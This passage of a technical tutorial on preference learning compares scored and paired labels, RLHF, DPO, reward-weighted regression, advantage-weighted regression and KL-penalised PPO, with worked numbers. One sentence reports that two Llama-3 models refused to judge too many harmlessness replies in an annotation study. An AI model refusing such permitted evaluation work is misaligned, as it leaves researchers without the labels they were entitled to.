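Suppose an annotator scores three replies to one prompt 9, 8 and 2, and three replies to another prompt 4, 3 and 2. The table shows how three kinds of training would use these scores. The regression weight is exp(advantage/β) with β = 2, where the advantage is a reply's score minus the expected reward, taken here as the average score for that prompt.

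| Prompt | Score | Regression weight | Keep the best | Best against worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.79 | Kept | Chosen |
| 1 | 8 | 2.30 | Dropped | Unused |
| 1 | 2 | 0.11 | Dropped | Rejected |
| 2 | 4 | 1.65 | Kept | Chosen |
| 2 | 3 | 1.00 | Dropped | Unused |
| 2 | 2 | 0.61 | Dropped | Rejected |

Suppose one prompt's three replies are rated 9, 8 and 2, and another's range from 4 down to 2. Keeping only the best reply to each prompt gives the 9 and the 4 equal influence and discards the 8. Pairing the best reply with the worst treats a gap of 7 points like a gap of 2. A developer could form all three pairs for each prompt, but then 9 over 8 would count as much as 9 over 2. Collecting many votes on each pair would reveal the size of the gaps, since wider gaps produce more lopsided votes. With one vote per pair, a model can only infer the size of a gap from similar pairs elsewhere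 in the data.

Losing this information can help when annotators use the rating scale differently. A stricter annotator might give the first three replies 6, 5 and 1. The order is the same, so the pairs don't change, but the regression weights become 2.72, 1.65 and 0.22. Using pairs removes such differences between annotators, but it also removes information about how much better one reply is than another.

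### Scores or choices from an AI annotator

People compare replies more consistently than they score them, but AI annotators may be different. He et al. tested ten language models as annotators on about 1,000 pairs of replies from each of three datasets in which people had already marked the better one. In one condition, the annotator scored each reply separately from 1 to 10, and the reply with the better score counted as its choice. In the other, it saw both replies and picked one. The researchers ran this condition with the replies in both orders and averaged the results.

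The table gives the percentage agreement with human labels, first for scores and then for direct choices.

| Annotator | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79.3 / 72.8 | 74.3 / 68.1 | 81.6 / 60.3 |
| GPT-4 | 76.1 / 72.9 | 73.8 / 73.7 | 79.1 / 55.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 75.0 / 71.4 | 73.3 / 71.2 | 73.9 / 67.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.3 / 65.7 | 72.1 / 66.4 | 61.9 / 61.4 |
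| Llama-3-70B | 73.7 / 58.1 | 73.1 / 69.8 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.2 / 61.0 | 70.2 / 66.0 | – |
| Mistral-8x7B | 75.9 / 67.8 | 72.4 / 68.6 | 72.1 / 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.9 / 64.6 | 68.1 / 67.0 | 70.1 / 63.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.8 / 68.5 | 72.4 / 67.4 | 74.4 / 68.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.9 / 67.4 | 70.7 / 66.7 | 72.7 / 67.4 |

Scores did better in every reported case, but the results were nearly tied for GPT-4 on helpfulness, Qwen2-7B on harmlessness and Llama-3-8B on summaries. The two Llama-3 models have no harmlessness results because they refused to judge too many of the replies.

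Part of the gap comes from the order of the replies. The annotators tended to pick the second reply, so average agreement rose from 63.0% to 69.3% when the human-preferred reply moved from first to second. The 70-billion-parameter Llama showed the largest effect, agreeing with people on summaries 27.5% of the time in one order and 93.8% in the other. Scoring replies one at a time avoids this bias.

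The wording of the prompt may have affected the harmlessness results. Annotators were told to choose the more harmful reply, but the prompt ended with "Preferred Response=", which invites the opposite answer. That could explain why GPT-4, a strong annotator elsewhere, reached only 55.6%. Whole-number scores must also produce ties often, and the paper doesn't explain how these were counted. If they were left out, the scores were tested on an easier set of pairs. The helpfulness results are probably the best guide for a chatbot developer, and there the advantage of scores ranged from 0.1 to 6.2 points.

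### When a reward model is worth training

A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it. Labelling new replies with the same reward model doesn't add any information about those preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy, however many comparisons there are, if three conditions hold. The reward models and policies must be able to express the same set of rewards, the policies must include the optimum, and both methods must find their exact optima.

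In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the models can't express everything they should. They assume unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, replies sampled from the reference model, and perfect optimisation. They judge each policy by the RLHF objective under the true reward.

| Can express the true reward? | Can express the best policy? | Result |
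|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards, otherwise either can win |

A limited policy will inevitably make some errors. DPO fits the pairs that are most common in the data most closely, even if a good policy would rarely give those replies. RLHF scores the policy's own replies and picks the best policy available. If the reward model is limited instead, RLHF optimises an incorrect reward, while DPO can still fit the preferences exactly.

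Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, in which the current policy supplies the replies for new comparisons. It can't always close the gap when only the policy is limited, but it can beat both RLHF and standard DPO when the policy and reward model are limited in the same way.

They checked these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen and the true reward was available. Online DPO beat RLHF when the whole policy was trainable but only the last layers of the reward model were. The first comparison gives RLHF an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because nobody training a real chatbot has the true reward.

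When data is limited and the reward is simple, RLHF can do better than DPO even if both models could express the right answer. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token replies, where each token has d numerical features and only k of them affect the reward for the first token. A reward model can concentrate on those k features, but DPO has to learn how good the first token is as a start to the reply. That also depends on what the reference model would write next, so it can involve all d features.

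When only k of d features matter, the reward model's squared error after n comparisons is at most about k log(d)/n, while DPO's is at least about d/n, ignoring constants. Suppose 50 of 1,000 features matter, which is close to the 4–8% that Shi and colleagues cite from a study of a real reward model. Then k log d is about 345, so the reward model would need roughly a third as many comparisons as DPO for the same error.

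Besides a simple reward, this result assumes that the reward model's estimator is designed for a reward that depends on few features and searches for the best small set of them, which is generally impractical when there are many features. The paper also analyses a practical estimator, but its guarantee is weaker, with an error of at most about √(k log(d)/n). The lower bound on DPO's error applies only once n is around d² or more. With a million comparisons in the example, the upper bound for the practical estimator is about 0.019 and the lower bound for DPO is 0.001, so the theorem doesn't show that the practical version beats DPO. Zhang and colleagues caution that the strongest separations in this theory rely on stylised constructions.

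The paper's experiments give some support to the broader idea. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, both as a reward model and with DPO, and used each version to predict preferences. The reward model did better than DPO as the data became scarcer.

### Judging and generating

Swamy and colleagues offer a different account of why a reward model helps. For many tasks, recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. A model that judges routes through a maze has to learn only that a route must reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a model that finds its own route has to learn which direction to take at every junction. In their view, the comparisons are enough to learn a simple judge, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best according to some simple judge, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

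The argument holds only if judging is simpler for the task and neural networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, even when they are large enough to learn complicated ones. The second condition is plausible but not proved for language models.

They tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia models, using DPO as the optimiser throughout so that only the data differed. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post and a reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair. Although the reward model was trained on the same comparisons as offline DPO, online training scored about 10 to 12 percentage points higher across a range of dataset sizes when GPT-4o judged the summaries. Nearly tripling the number of posts used in online training barely helped, so the benefit didn't seem to come from having more samples. A reward model much smaller than the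 policy was about as good at selecting summaries as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when generating is no harder than judging. The researchers tried two such tasks:

- For two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- For summaries scored by their word overlap with a human-written one, it brought no improvement. A perfect judge would have to know the human summary, and a model that knew it could simply copy it.

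Both results fit the prediction, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement, and a reward model that isn't given the human summary can't reliably measure overlap with it. Still, the experiments are reasonable evidence for training a reward model when good replies are much easier to recognise than to write. This is true of many conversational requests, though a confident answer on an unfamiliar subject can be as hard to judge as to write.

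### Reward scale, noise and coverage

Exponential weights depend on the scale of the scores, so a β that suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is usually too small for a ten-point scale. Faye and colleagues standardise the scores over the whole dataset to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This makes β easier to choose but doesn't correct for a strict annotator or an easy prompt.

Under exponential weighting, random errors in scores raise the average weight. If a reply's score is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, its average weight is 1.54 times what it should be with β = 1, and 3.76 times with β = 0.5. Equal noise in every score would do little harm in a large dataset, because every weight would grow by the same factor. But replies that annotators disagree about would gain an advantage over replies they agree on.

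Errors in comparisons have the opposite effect and make preferences look weaker. If a random 10% of labels are reversed, a reply whose reward is higher by 1 wins 68% of the time instead of 73%, which implies a reward gap of 0.78. A true gap of 5 shrinks to about 2.1. A reward model trained on these labels underestimates large differences, and DPO moves the policy less than it should.

The size of the true reward gaps also affects online DPO. When Shi and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, online DPO fell further behind RLHF as the rewards grew. This matches their theory, in which the online DPO loss approximates the RLHF objective poorly when reward gaps are large and the policy fits them badly.

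KTO is less sensitive to some labelling errors. If the policy gives a liked reply a much lower probability than the reference model does, so that β(s − z) = −5, the label may well be a mistake. KTO gives this reply about 1/38 of the gradient weight it would have at β(s − z) = 0. DPO, by contrast, gives a pair that it ranks wrongly by 5 almost twice the weight of a pair whose replies it scores equally. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn.

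Their theorem on contradictory labels is less persuasive. It shows that the DPO optimum can assign a higher probability to a reply that only a minority prefers. But if 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B and β = 0.1, this happens only when the reference model makes B more than 58 times as likely as A. Even then, DPO raises the probability of A relative to B, and RLHF with an accurate reward would reach the same optimum.

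Some prompts are hardly worth labelling. If a user asks "Are you an AI assistant?", the model's replies will be nearly identical, and the model will learn little from comparing them. To find more useful prompts, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample several replies to each prompt and use an existing reward model to estimate the probability that each reply would beat each other reply. The variance of these probabilities is 0 if every comparison is a toss-up, and it can't exceed 0.25. The researchers prove that the size of a DPO update is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, so a prompt with low variance can't change the model much.

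Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave better benchmark results than training on all of them. In a related test, reward models with only 1 billion parameters could select useful prompts. A developer could therefore sample replies cheaply and pay for labels only where they are likely to matter, though this requires a reward model even for DPO.

The choice of replies to label matters too. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof that gaps in the data, like the missing reply C, are a bigger problem for DPO than for online methods. They don't think this explains the whole advantage of online training, since adding a KL penalty to DPO removes only part of that advantage. Bought or downloaded pairs often contain other models' replies, which may be very unlike what the developer's own model would produce. Sampling replies from the reference model before sending them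 to annotators gives RWR the data its derivation requires and brings DPO closer to the conditions that Shi and colleagues assume.

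## Training with reward-weighted regression

With scored replies from the reference model, a developer needs little more than an ordinary SFT script. One round of reward-weighted regression goes as follows:

1. Sample several replies to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score every reply.
3. Turn each score into a weight.
4. Run SFT, multiplying each reply's loss by its weight.
5. Stop, or return to step 1 with the new model.

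Mukherjee and colleagues call the simplest version ReFit. They use the reward itself as the weight, after rescaling it from 0–10 to 0–1. Training takes one pass through the data and doesn't require running a reward model, critic or reference model.

Step 4 can go wrong if the SFT script divides each reply's loss by its number of tokens, as some do. A 300-token reply then gets only a third of the weight of a 100-token reply with the same score.

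### Why raw weighting raises the reward

Minimising the SFT loss multiplied by the reward maximises a lower bound on the expected reward. Let π₀ be the policy that produced the replies, π the policy being trained and V(π) the expected reward of π. For each reply y, let u(y) = π(y)/π₀(y). Mukherjee and colleagues prove the bound in four steps.

1. The expected reward is V(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ π₀(y) r(y) u(y).
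2. For every positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. The two sides are equal only at u = 1.
3. If no reward is negative, multiplying both sides by π₀(y) r(y) preserves the inequality. Summing over replies gives V(π) ≥ Σ π₀(y) r(y) [1 + log u(y)]. Call the right-hand side B(π).
4. Since log u(y) = log π(y) − log π₀(y), B(π) equals Σ π₀(y) r(y) log π(y) plus a constant that doesn't depend on π.

Reward-weighted SFT maximises the sum in step 4. When π = π₀, every u is 1 and B equals V. Any policy that raises B above this value has a higher expected reward than π₀, because V(π) ≥ B(π) > B(π₀) = V(π₀).

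In the houseplant example, the reference model's expected reward is 0.43. Moving to the raw-reward target probabilities of 0.23, 0.35 and 0.42 raises B to 0.51 and the true expected reward to 0.60.

The guarantee covers only comparisons with π₀. A policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 has an expected reward of 0.85, but its B is 0.20. Moving from this policy to the raw-reward target would raise B but lower the expected reward. Mukherjee and colleagues write that a policy that improves the bound also improves the reward, but this is true only for improvements over the policy that supplied the data.

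Step 3 fails for negative rewards because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. If r = −1 and u = 2, the true contribution is proportional to −2, while the supposed lower bound gives −1.69.

The bound also loosens as the policy moves, and it loosens quickly for long replies. If training makes each token of a 300-token reply just 1% more likely, the whole reply becomes about 20 times as likely, but 1 + log u is only about 4. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes the same loosening for rewards of 0 and 1, where the method reduces to SFT on the correct replies. Sampling new replies makes the bound exact again at the current policy.

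### Baselines and negative weights

Raw weights differ little between good and bad replies when all the rewards are high. If the rewards lie between 9 and 10, the best reply counts only 11% more than the worst. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the updates are also about ten times as large as they would be on a scale from 0 to 1. Modern optimisers compensate for much of this increase by adjusting their step size to the typical gradient, but they can't widen the 11% gap between replies.

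Subtracting 9 from every reward would fix this example and keep the weights non-negative. But if a single reply scored 2, the developer could subtract no more than 2 without making a weight negative, and the good replies would again have similar weights. Developers more commonly subtract the average reward for the prompt.

SWiFt, the second algorithm from Mukherjee and colleagues, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Rewards of 9, 9.5 and 10 become −1, 0 and 1. This removes differences between easy and hard prompts, but it also gives full weight to differences that are probably noise, because rewards of 9.00, 9.01 and 9.02 become the same three values. If all the rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero, and the program has to skip the prompt or add a small constant to the divisor.

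Standardising doesn't change which policy is best if a single policy is best on every prompt. That is a reasonable assumption for a large model, which can respond differently to each prompt. However, the lower bound no longer holds. Mukherjee and colleagues can only limit the error of the approximation, and their limit grows with the largest value of u.

Replies with below-average rewards now have negative weights, so training pushes them down. In the houseplant example, subtracting the average of 0.43 and multiplying by the sampling frequencies gives a loss of

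0.115 log π(A) − 0.021 log π(B) − 0.094 log π(C).

As the probability of A approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, and so does the loss. With only three replies, this does little harm because the policy approaches probabilities of 0, 0.18 and 0.82. But in a neural network, the same parameters produce every reply, so continually lowering the probability of one reply can damage the rest. The probability it loses may also go to replies that nobody has scored.

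Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why online training mostly escapes this problem. Once a bad reply becomes unlikely, the model seldom samples it, so training seldom pushes its probability down further. A fixed dataset presents the same reply on every pass, so training keeps lowering its probability. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics with weights of 1 and −1, accuracy fell substantially as the policy moved away from its data. In such a run, a falling loss doesn't show that the model is improving. Better warning signs are garbled text and a falling log-probability for good replies as well as bad ones.

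The size of the baseline also matters. Subtracting a baseline c from every reward adds c times the average log-probability of the data to the loss. A positive c pushes the policy away from everything in the dataset, including the good replies, while a negative c adds ordinary SFT. These effects cancel on average when the policy generates its own data, but not when the data are older. With older data, a baseline somewhat below the average reward is safer because it still pulls the policy towards replies in the dataset.

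*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) gives a theoretical basis for setting the baseline below the average. Its guarantee requires data that cover every policy the model could represent when the baseline is the average, but only the policy the developer hopes to match when the baseline is lower.

There are several ways to keep negative weights under control:

- **Train briefly.** SWiFt, like ReFit, makes a single pass through the data.
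- **Weaken the push.** *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts failed replies in a separate loss term with its own coefficient, and clips their weights.
- **Let the push fade.** Le Roux and colleagues multiply each negative weight by π(y)/π₀(y), capped at 1. Once a reply is less likely than it was in the data, training lowers its probability instead of the logarithm of its probability. A probability can't fall below zero, so the loss has a lower limit.
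- **Include the KL penalty in the reward.** Cao and colleagues subtract β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] from each reward before subtracting the average. At the RLHF optimum this adjusted reward is the same for every reply, so all the weights are zero and training comes to rest.

The last two options need probabilities from the current policy throughout training, so they are less simple than weighted SFT. Stale data can also upset the balance between positive and negative weights, even when they sum to zero. *ASymPO* (2026) notes that each reply's contribution to the loss also depends on its current log-probability, so either the positively or the negatively weighted replies can come to dominate.

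### Exponential weights and effective sample size

Weights of exp(advantage/β) avoid these difficulties because they are always positive, but a few replies can account for nearly all of the training signal. The effective sample size measures this concentration as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each reply. Four equal weights give a value of 4, and a single non-zero weight gives 1.

Suppose four replies have advantages of −1.2, −0.3, 0.4 and 1.1. The table shows each reply's share of the total weight.

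| β | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 23% | 27% | 31% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 5% | 13% | 27% | 54% | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 94% | 1.1 |

Training is close to plain SFT at β = 5 and close to imitating a single reply at β = 0.25. In the second case, if that reply's score was too high by chance, the other three replies do almost nothing to correct the error.

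Across a whole dataset, a smaller β also concentrates the weight on fewer replies. If the advantages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the effective sample size is roughly exp(−1/β²) times the number of replies. With 10,000 replies, that is about 3,700 at β = 1 but only about 180 at β = 0.5. For much smaller β, the formula gives less than one reply, and in practice the few replies with the highest scores determine the result. A developer can calculate the effective sample size before training, since it requires only the scores.

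Weight clipping sets a maximum weight. A cap of 20 reduces the largest weight in the β = 0.25 row from 81 to 20 and raises the effective sample size from 1.1 to 1.5. A cap of 5 raises it to 2.1. But clipping gives every reply above the cap the same weight, so it trains the policy toward a slightly different target.

A cap on the weights can affect a large share of replies. Peng and colleagues used β = 0.05 and a cap of 20, so any reply with an advantage above 0.15 reached the cap. He and colleagues used the same two numbers for Direct Advantage Regression, with advantages already divided by their standard deviation. If we assume those advantages follow a bell curve and ignore the method's correction for drift, about 44% of replies reach the cap, another 44% have weights below 0.05, and only about one in eight falls in between.

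That is close to keeping the above-average replies and discarding the rest, so it makes little use of the graded scores that He and colleagues give as a reason for the method. In their helpfulness tests, replacing 0.05 with 0.01 or 0.03 made little difference and 0.1 gave worse results, which suggests that softer weights weren't better. A cap of 20 did better than the higher and lower caps they tried.

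### Advantage-weighted regression

The advantage requires an estimate of the reward expected for each prompt. One option is to average the scores of several replies to the same prompt. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), the method of Peng and colleagues, instead trains a second network. Each round has two regressions:

1. Fit a value network V(x) to predict the reward from the situation x, by minimising the squared error (r − V(x))².
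2. Fit the policy with SFT weights of exp((r − V(x))/β).

For a chatbot, x would be the conversation so far. The value network can learn from similar prompts, so AWR can calculate an advantage even when a prompt has only one reply.

Peng and colleagues derived the exponential weight by solving for the policy that improves most on the sampling policy while staying within a fixed KL divergence of it. In the derivation, β is the Lagrange multiplier that enforces this limit, but in practice they set β to a constant.

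AWR's gain over plain RWR depended on the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simulated human body learning a cartwheel scored 0.03 with RWR and 0.78 with AWR. A simulated dog learning to trot scored 0.86 with both.

AWR also kept the 50,000 most recent samples in a replay buffer and added about 2,000 in each round. Smaller buffers sometimes made training unstable, possibly because the networks overfitted. Larger buffers made training steadier but slower, since the KL limit ties the policy to a mixture of old policies that changes slowly. Chatbot developers face a similar choice about whether to keep replies from earlier rounds.

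An advantage calculated from one reply contains no information about the other replies the model could have given. Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues prove in *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) that AWR converges to copying the data if every situation in the data has only one action. With one reply y to a prompt, the loss is −w log π(y), which is minimised at π(y) = 1 for any positive weight w. At that minimum, the model gives a terrible reply with a weight of 0.01 the same probability as an excellent one with a weight of 3.

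The problem showed up in a game of flipping bits from 0 to 1. AWR began to fail at eight bits, while a version that considered several actions in each situation still did well at 30.

The theorem assumes a flexible model and training to convergence. In a short run, a reply with a small weight changes the model very little, and what the model learns from one prompt carries over to others. He and colleagues found that one reply per prompt worked almost as well as several, but they made only four updates on each batch before sampling a new one. The theorem matters more to a developer who plans many passes over a small chat log.

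### Repeated rounds and the original model

A round of exponential weighting keeps the policy near the model that supplied the replies. In the second round, that model is the result of the first, so the weights compound. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) states the rule for a class of models often used to generate images, and the same algebra holds for language models. If every fit is exact, each round multiplies the previous policy by exp(r/β) and rescales it. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to

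π_ref(y) × exp(k r(y)/β).

This is the target for a single round with β/k in place of β. Five rounds at β = 0.5 therefore lead to the same policy as one at β = 0.1. In the houseplant example, the probability of C rises from 0.44 after the first round to 0.97 after the fifth.

Raw weights also compound over repeated rounds. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) shows that each round multiplies the policy by the expected reward, and that repeated rounds approach the highest possible reward. This convergence is also a risk for a chatbot, because it can eliminate all but one response. Five raw-weighted rounds on the houseplant prompt give probabilities of 0.00, 0.07 and 0.93, and further rounds would leave only C.

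Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) restores the tie with a second KL term. If π_t is the policy that supplied the latest replies and A(y) is the advantage, He and colleagues maximise

expected A − α KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β KL(π ‖ π_t).

The first penalty limits drift from the original model, and the second limits the change in one round. The same algebra that gave the RLHF optimum gives a best policy proportional to

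π_ref(y)^(α/(α+β)) × π_t(y)^(β/(α+β)) × exp(A(y)/(α+β)).

Since the replies come from π_t, the SFT weight is this expression divided by π_t(y):

w(y) = [π_ref(y)/π_t(y)]^(α/(α+β)) × exp(A(y)/(α+β)).

The exponential factor works as before, with α + β in place of β. The other factor reduces the weight of replies that earlier rounds have already made more likely. If α = β and a reply is now eight times as likely as under the reference model, this factor is 1/√8, or about 0.35. DAR caps the product of the two factors, whereas AWR caps the exponential factor, the only one it uses.

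With the extra factor, repeated updates bring the policy closer to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/α), divided by its normaliser, provided every fit is exact and the developer doesn't rescale the advantages. This is the RLHF optimum with α as the penalty coefficient. The other coefficient, β, affects only how quickly the policy gets there. The table gives the probability of C in the houseplant example.

| Rounds | RWR, β = 0.5 | DAR, α = β = 0.25 |
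|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The strength of the tie depends on α. In their main experiments, He and colleagues set α + β to 0.05 and α to a tenth of that, 0.005. The corresponding limit would be extremely narrow, so much of the restraint on the policy probably came from the cap, a low learning rate and the length of the run. The reference term still had a visible effect, since raising α's share from 10% towards 80% produced shorter replies and lower win rates. They recommend a larger share when the starting model is already close to what the developer wants, and used 40% for an instruction-tuned model.

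### Filtering as a limiting case

In best-of-n fine-tuning, a developer samples n replies to each prompt and runs SFT on the one with the highest score, without calculating weights. Exponential weighting reduces to this method as β approaches zero, if the weights for each prompt add up to 1 and no two replies tie for the top score.

Although the weights are extreme, the resulting policy needn't be, because n is finite and the best reply varies from one set of samples to the next. For the houseplant prompt with n = 4, C is the best reply whenever it is sampled, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59. The target probabilities are 0.06 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.59 for C. With n = 16 they are 0.00, 0.03 and 0.97, the same as the exponential target at β = 0.1 to two decimal places. Increasing n therefore has much the same effect as decreasing β.

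Best-of-n fine-tuning depends only on the ranking of the replies, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter, but a prompt with only poor replies counts as much as any other.

A threshold avoids this problem by keeping every reply above a certain score. Le Roux and colleagues include STaR, ReST and other well-known methods for training on a model's own successful answers in this family, and describe them as reward-weighted SFT without the negative examples. A threshold loses information, and Mukherjee and colleagues also object that it is one more setting to choose. A filter can still be sensible when the scores are reliable enough to separate good replies from bad but too noisy to show how good each one is.

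### Signs that training is going wrong

When the weights are too even, RWR is effectively plain SFT, and the effective sample size is almost equal to the number of replies. This probably happened in NVIDIA's test of RWR. A developer can test for this directly by training a second model with every weight set to 1. If the two models get similar scores on new prompts, the weighting has added nothing, and the developer should lower β or subtract a baseline.

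A model can also stop improving once its typical reply is about as good as the best replies in its data. Weighted SFT raises the probability of replies already sampled and has no direct way to discover better ones. If the trained model's average score levels off near the average score of the best of n replies from the starting model, more passes over the same data are unlikely to help. Le Roux and colleagues observe that training only on positive examples keeps the policy close to its source, which limits progress until the developer samples again.

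Replies from people or stronger models can raise this ceiling, though not always. In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained models on groups of eight answers to mathematics problems: one from an expert, three from a 72-billion-parameter model and four from the model in training. On one test, the larger model's answers raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy only from 68.1% to 70.5%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model did better without them, possibly because the larger model's style of reasoning was too different from its own.

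Unfamiliar replies also take up a large share of the training signal. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient as a reinforcement learning update with a weight of 1/π(y), and argue that this weight makes training unstable when the example has a low probability under the model. This overstates the danger, because a model that samples its own replies would produce such a reply with probability π(y), which cancels the weight. The gradient with respect to a token's own logit, its score before conversion to a probability, has size 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. It is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.1 for one with probability 0.9. Unlikely tokens therefore get larger updates, but the gradient at the logit never exceeds 1.

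Wu and colleagues multiply each token's loss by its probability, which shrinks the update for the unlikely token to about 0.01. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 15.7 points, compared with 2.1 for ordinary SFT. In conversation, the same change might reduce variety, since it favours wording to which the model already gives high probability.

Loss of variety is easy to miss because the average score can keep rising. To detect it, a developer can sample ten replies to the same prompt before and after each round and compare their openings, structure and advice. Another sign is a sharp fall in the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. The likely causes are a small β, too many rounds or repeated passes over a few highly weighted replies. If the replies have become nearly identical, the developer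 can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a larger β, or with a larger α in DAR. Restoring variety from the narrowed model is harder because it seldom produces the alternatives that reweighting would need.

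## Training with RLHF and a KL penalty

During RLHF, the policy keeps writing new replies that nobody has rated. The developer therefore trains a reward model on the preference pairs first, then repeats this cycle:

1. Sample replies from the current policy for a batch of prompts.
2. Score each reply with the reward model.
3. Subtract the KL penalty.
4. Estimate the advantages.
5. Update the policy once or several times, then return to step 1.

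### Fitting the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. The output at the end of a reply is its reward. For a chosen reply c and a rejected reply l, the loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability:

−log σ(r(c) − r(l)).

The loss is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.05 if the chosen reply leads by 3 and 1.31 if it trails by 1. The gradients with respect to the reward gap are 0.50, 0.05 and 0.73 in size, respectively. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly, including any that a rater mislabelled, therefore have the most effect on training.

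The labellers for InstructGPT ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and nine replies make 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch.

Many reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, but Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one reference reply makes the solution unique. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero over a set of known replies. This shift cancels out of the advantages, but it gives a new critic a more convenient starting point.

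As the policy changes, its replies become less like those the reward model learned from. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even unlimited comparisons of the SFT model's replies may not prevent the resulting errors if the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. They retrain the reward model at intervals on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs the current policy would be likely to write. This needs no new labels, and it improved on ordinary PPO for summaries and chatbot instructions. The weights can become extreme for long replies. Raising them to a power below 1 makes them steadier but introduces some bias.

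### From rewards to updates

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore

the average of r(y) × ∇ log π(y) over replies y sampled from π.

For the first update on a fresh batch, this is the SFT gradient with each reply weighted by its reward, as in ReFit. Unlike ReFit, RLHF keeps replacing the batch, so the weights always apply to replies the policy currently gives.

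A policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ∇ log π(y) over replies sampled from it is zero. Subtracting a baseline from every reward therefore leaves the average update unchanged, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the reply. A good baseline makes the update much less noisy.

### The penalty in numbers

For a single reply, the reward after the penalty is

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

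Here are two replies to the same prompt, with β = 0.05.

| Reply | Reward | Log-probability ratio | Penalty | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8 | 12 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Second | 2.1 | 30 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The reward model scores the second reply higher, but the penalty reverses the order. The two would tie at β ≈ 0.017, where the extra penalty equals the 0.3 difference in reward. At β = 0.01, the second reply still scores higher after the penalty, 1.80 to 1.68.

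A log ratio of 12 means the policy is about 160,000 times as likely as the reference model to give this reply. Over 300 tokens, that is an average increase of about 4% in each token's probability. The log ratio of 30 corresponds to about 10.5% per token.

The KL divergence is the average of these log ratios over the policy's replies (*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, 2026), so a single ratio can be negative. A reply that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model therefore gets a small increase in reward.

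PPO needs a reward for every token. In the usual construction, described by Shen and colleagues, each token receives its own share of the KL penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. For example, if a reply with reward 1.8 has four tokens with log ratios of 0.5, −0.2, 1.0 and 0.7, and the penalty coefficient is 0.05, the token rewards are −0.025, 0.010, −0.050 and 1.765. The program calculates these rewards once, when it samples the reply, and keeps them fixed while it updates the policy.

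### Estimating advantages with a critic

PPO's critic is a network that reads the prompt and the reply so far and predicts how much reward is still to come. The change in this prediction gives each token some credit or blame. For token t, the one-step error is

δ_t = (token reward) + (critic's next estimate) − (critic's current estimate).

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines these errors by working backwards from the end of the reply, using A_t = δ_t + λA_{t+1}, where λ is between 0 and 1.

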